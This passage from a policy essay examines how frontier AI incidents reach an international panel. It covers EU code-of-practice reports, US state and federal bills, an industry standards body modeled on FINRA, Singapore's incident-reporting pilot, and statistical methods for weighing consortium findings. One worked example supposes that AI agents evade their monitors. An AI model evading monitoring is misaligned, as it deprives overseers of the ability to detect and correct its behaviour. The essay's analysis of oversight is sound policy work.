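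The EU has more of the evidence that panels want. Companies that sign its code of practice must send the AI Office a report before releasing a model, covering the model's characteristics and how the company assessed and reduced the risks (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025). METR notes that the code also covers harmful manipulation, which SB 53 does not. Yoshua Bengio, the UN panel's co-chair, helped write the rules for these reports as one of the code's chairs (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025), but his role on the panel gives him no right to read them. The AI Office could publish a yearly summary of what the reports have in common without any consortium's approval, though the confidentiality rules that bind EU officials would limit the detail.

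The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should reassure some lawyers. The law firm act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, is unsure that this will hold in practice.

American duties may change again soon. In November, advisers to California's governor recommended wider incident reporting and independent testing at every stage of a model's development, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). But the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July, would replace the states' rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting with its own. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, warns that the bill doesn't tie its ban on state duties to its federal duties, so if a court struck down the federal duties, the ban would survive and nobody would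 have to report anything.

### A standards body modeled on FINRA

In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body inspired by Hassabis's proposal, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that polices US stockbrokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on September 24 that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. By early December there was no public sign of a launch.

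*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the administration. A Chinese account of the same reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed a federal regulator. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

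The change removes the legal backing that makes FINRA effective. Most US brokerage firms that deal with the public must belong to FINRA by law. It can fine them or expel them from the business, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves its rules. The AI body would start with voluntary members and no announced enforcement powers, so a developer that disliked its standards could apparently leave.

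Its planned work would still matter to a panel. It would set norms for reporting safety incidents, support outside testing before release, spell out how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. Even on its own, a common reporting format would make counts somewhat more comparable across firms. The plans cover who would write the reports but not who would read them. A provision to send copies to international panels would be easiest to add now, while the founders are still drafting.

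Membership is unsettled too. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to face evaluation in the first round. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. 李 also cites a person who had worked with the FMF and doubted that another organization would solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new organization. The FMF's record partly supports that doubt. Three years after its launch, three of its four founders are planning a separate body to write the incident-reporting standards that the FMF never produced.

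### Reports from the people who use the models

At an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission on October 28, Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong suggested a small pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents, which would gather evidence from outside the developers. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, he said that information about the safety of frontier models now comes from their developers. Governments and businesses that use the models also run into serious failures and near misses, and these may not trigger any legal duty. Countries would first agree on common categories of incident and on what to share, then work out how to exchange it securely.

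No developer could veto such reports. But users cannot see an incident confined to a company's own systems, like OpenAI's July outage, so it would never appear in them. Wong also said that countries could draw on the UN panel's work. That would bring the panel's knowledge to the pilot, but the participants would still have to agree to send their reports to the panel.

Even a short second list of incidents would let a panel estimate how many incidents are on neither list, using a method ecologists use to count animals. If developers report 40 incidents in a year, users report 30, and 12 appear on both lists, then developers caught 12 of the users' 30, or 40%. If their 40 incidents are likewise 40% of the total, there were about 100, and 42 of them are on neither list. The estimate is probably too low, since users and developers tend to notice the same conspicuous incidents. The method also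 requires matching entries between the two lists, which heavy anonymization would prevent.

Britain's latest initiative is less useful for this purpose. The Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles launched with AI executives on December 4, call for developers and deployers to share responsibility for foreseeable harms. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the principles aren't meant to shape future regulation. The government planned to present its own ideas at the G20 meeting in Florida later that month.

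### Weighing what a panel can't check

Until rules like these exist, a panel that receives a pooled finding should print a label beside it explaining how the finding reached the panel. For example, the label could read, "This finding comes from one of six firms, name withheld. It was released by four votes of six. The custodian saw the logs. Nobody outside the consortium has repeated the test." If the panel doesn't know the release rule, it should note that on the label.

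A consortium's alarming findings deserve more weight than its reassuring ones. For example, a panel might start out 50% confident that members' agents often get around their monitors. If the consortium releases an alarming finding 26% of the time when this is true, and mistakenly releases one 1% of the time when it is false, such a release should raise the panel's confidence that the agents evade monitoring to 96%. Reassuring findings are weaker evidence because averages and narrow definitions can make poor results look acceptable. If one appears 90% of the time when the agents behave well and 30% of the time when they don't, it should raise the panel's confidence that they behave well only to 75%.

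A panel should also trace every finding to the test behind it. If two reassuring documents rest on the same test and the panel counts them separately, its confidence rises from 75% to 90% without any new evidence. This mistake is easy to make when findings are anonymous, because a firm may publish a result under its own name after the pool has released it anonymously. The custodian could prevent double counting by giving each test a number that stays the same wherever the result appears.

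A finding that nobody outside the consortium can check shouldn't be the only support for a main conclusion. The panel can still use it to decide what to look into next, and could, for example, ask a government institute with access to the models to repeat the test. If nobody has repeated it by the following year's report, the panel should say that the finding remains unconfirmed and give the date of the model it describes, which may be out of use by then.
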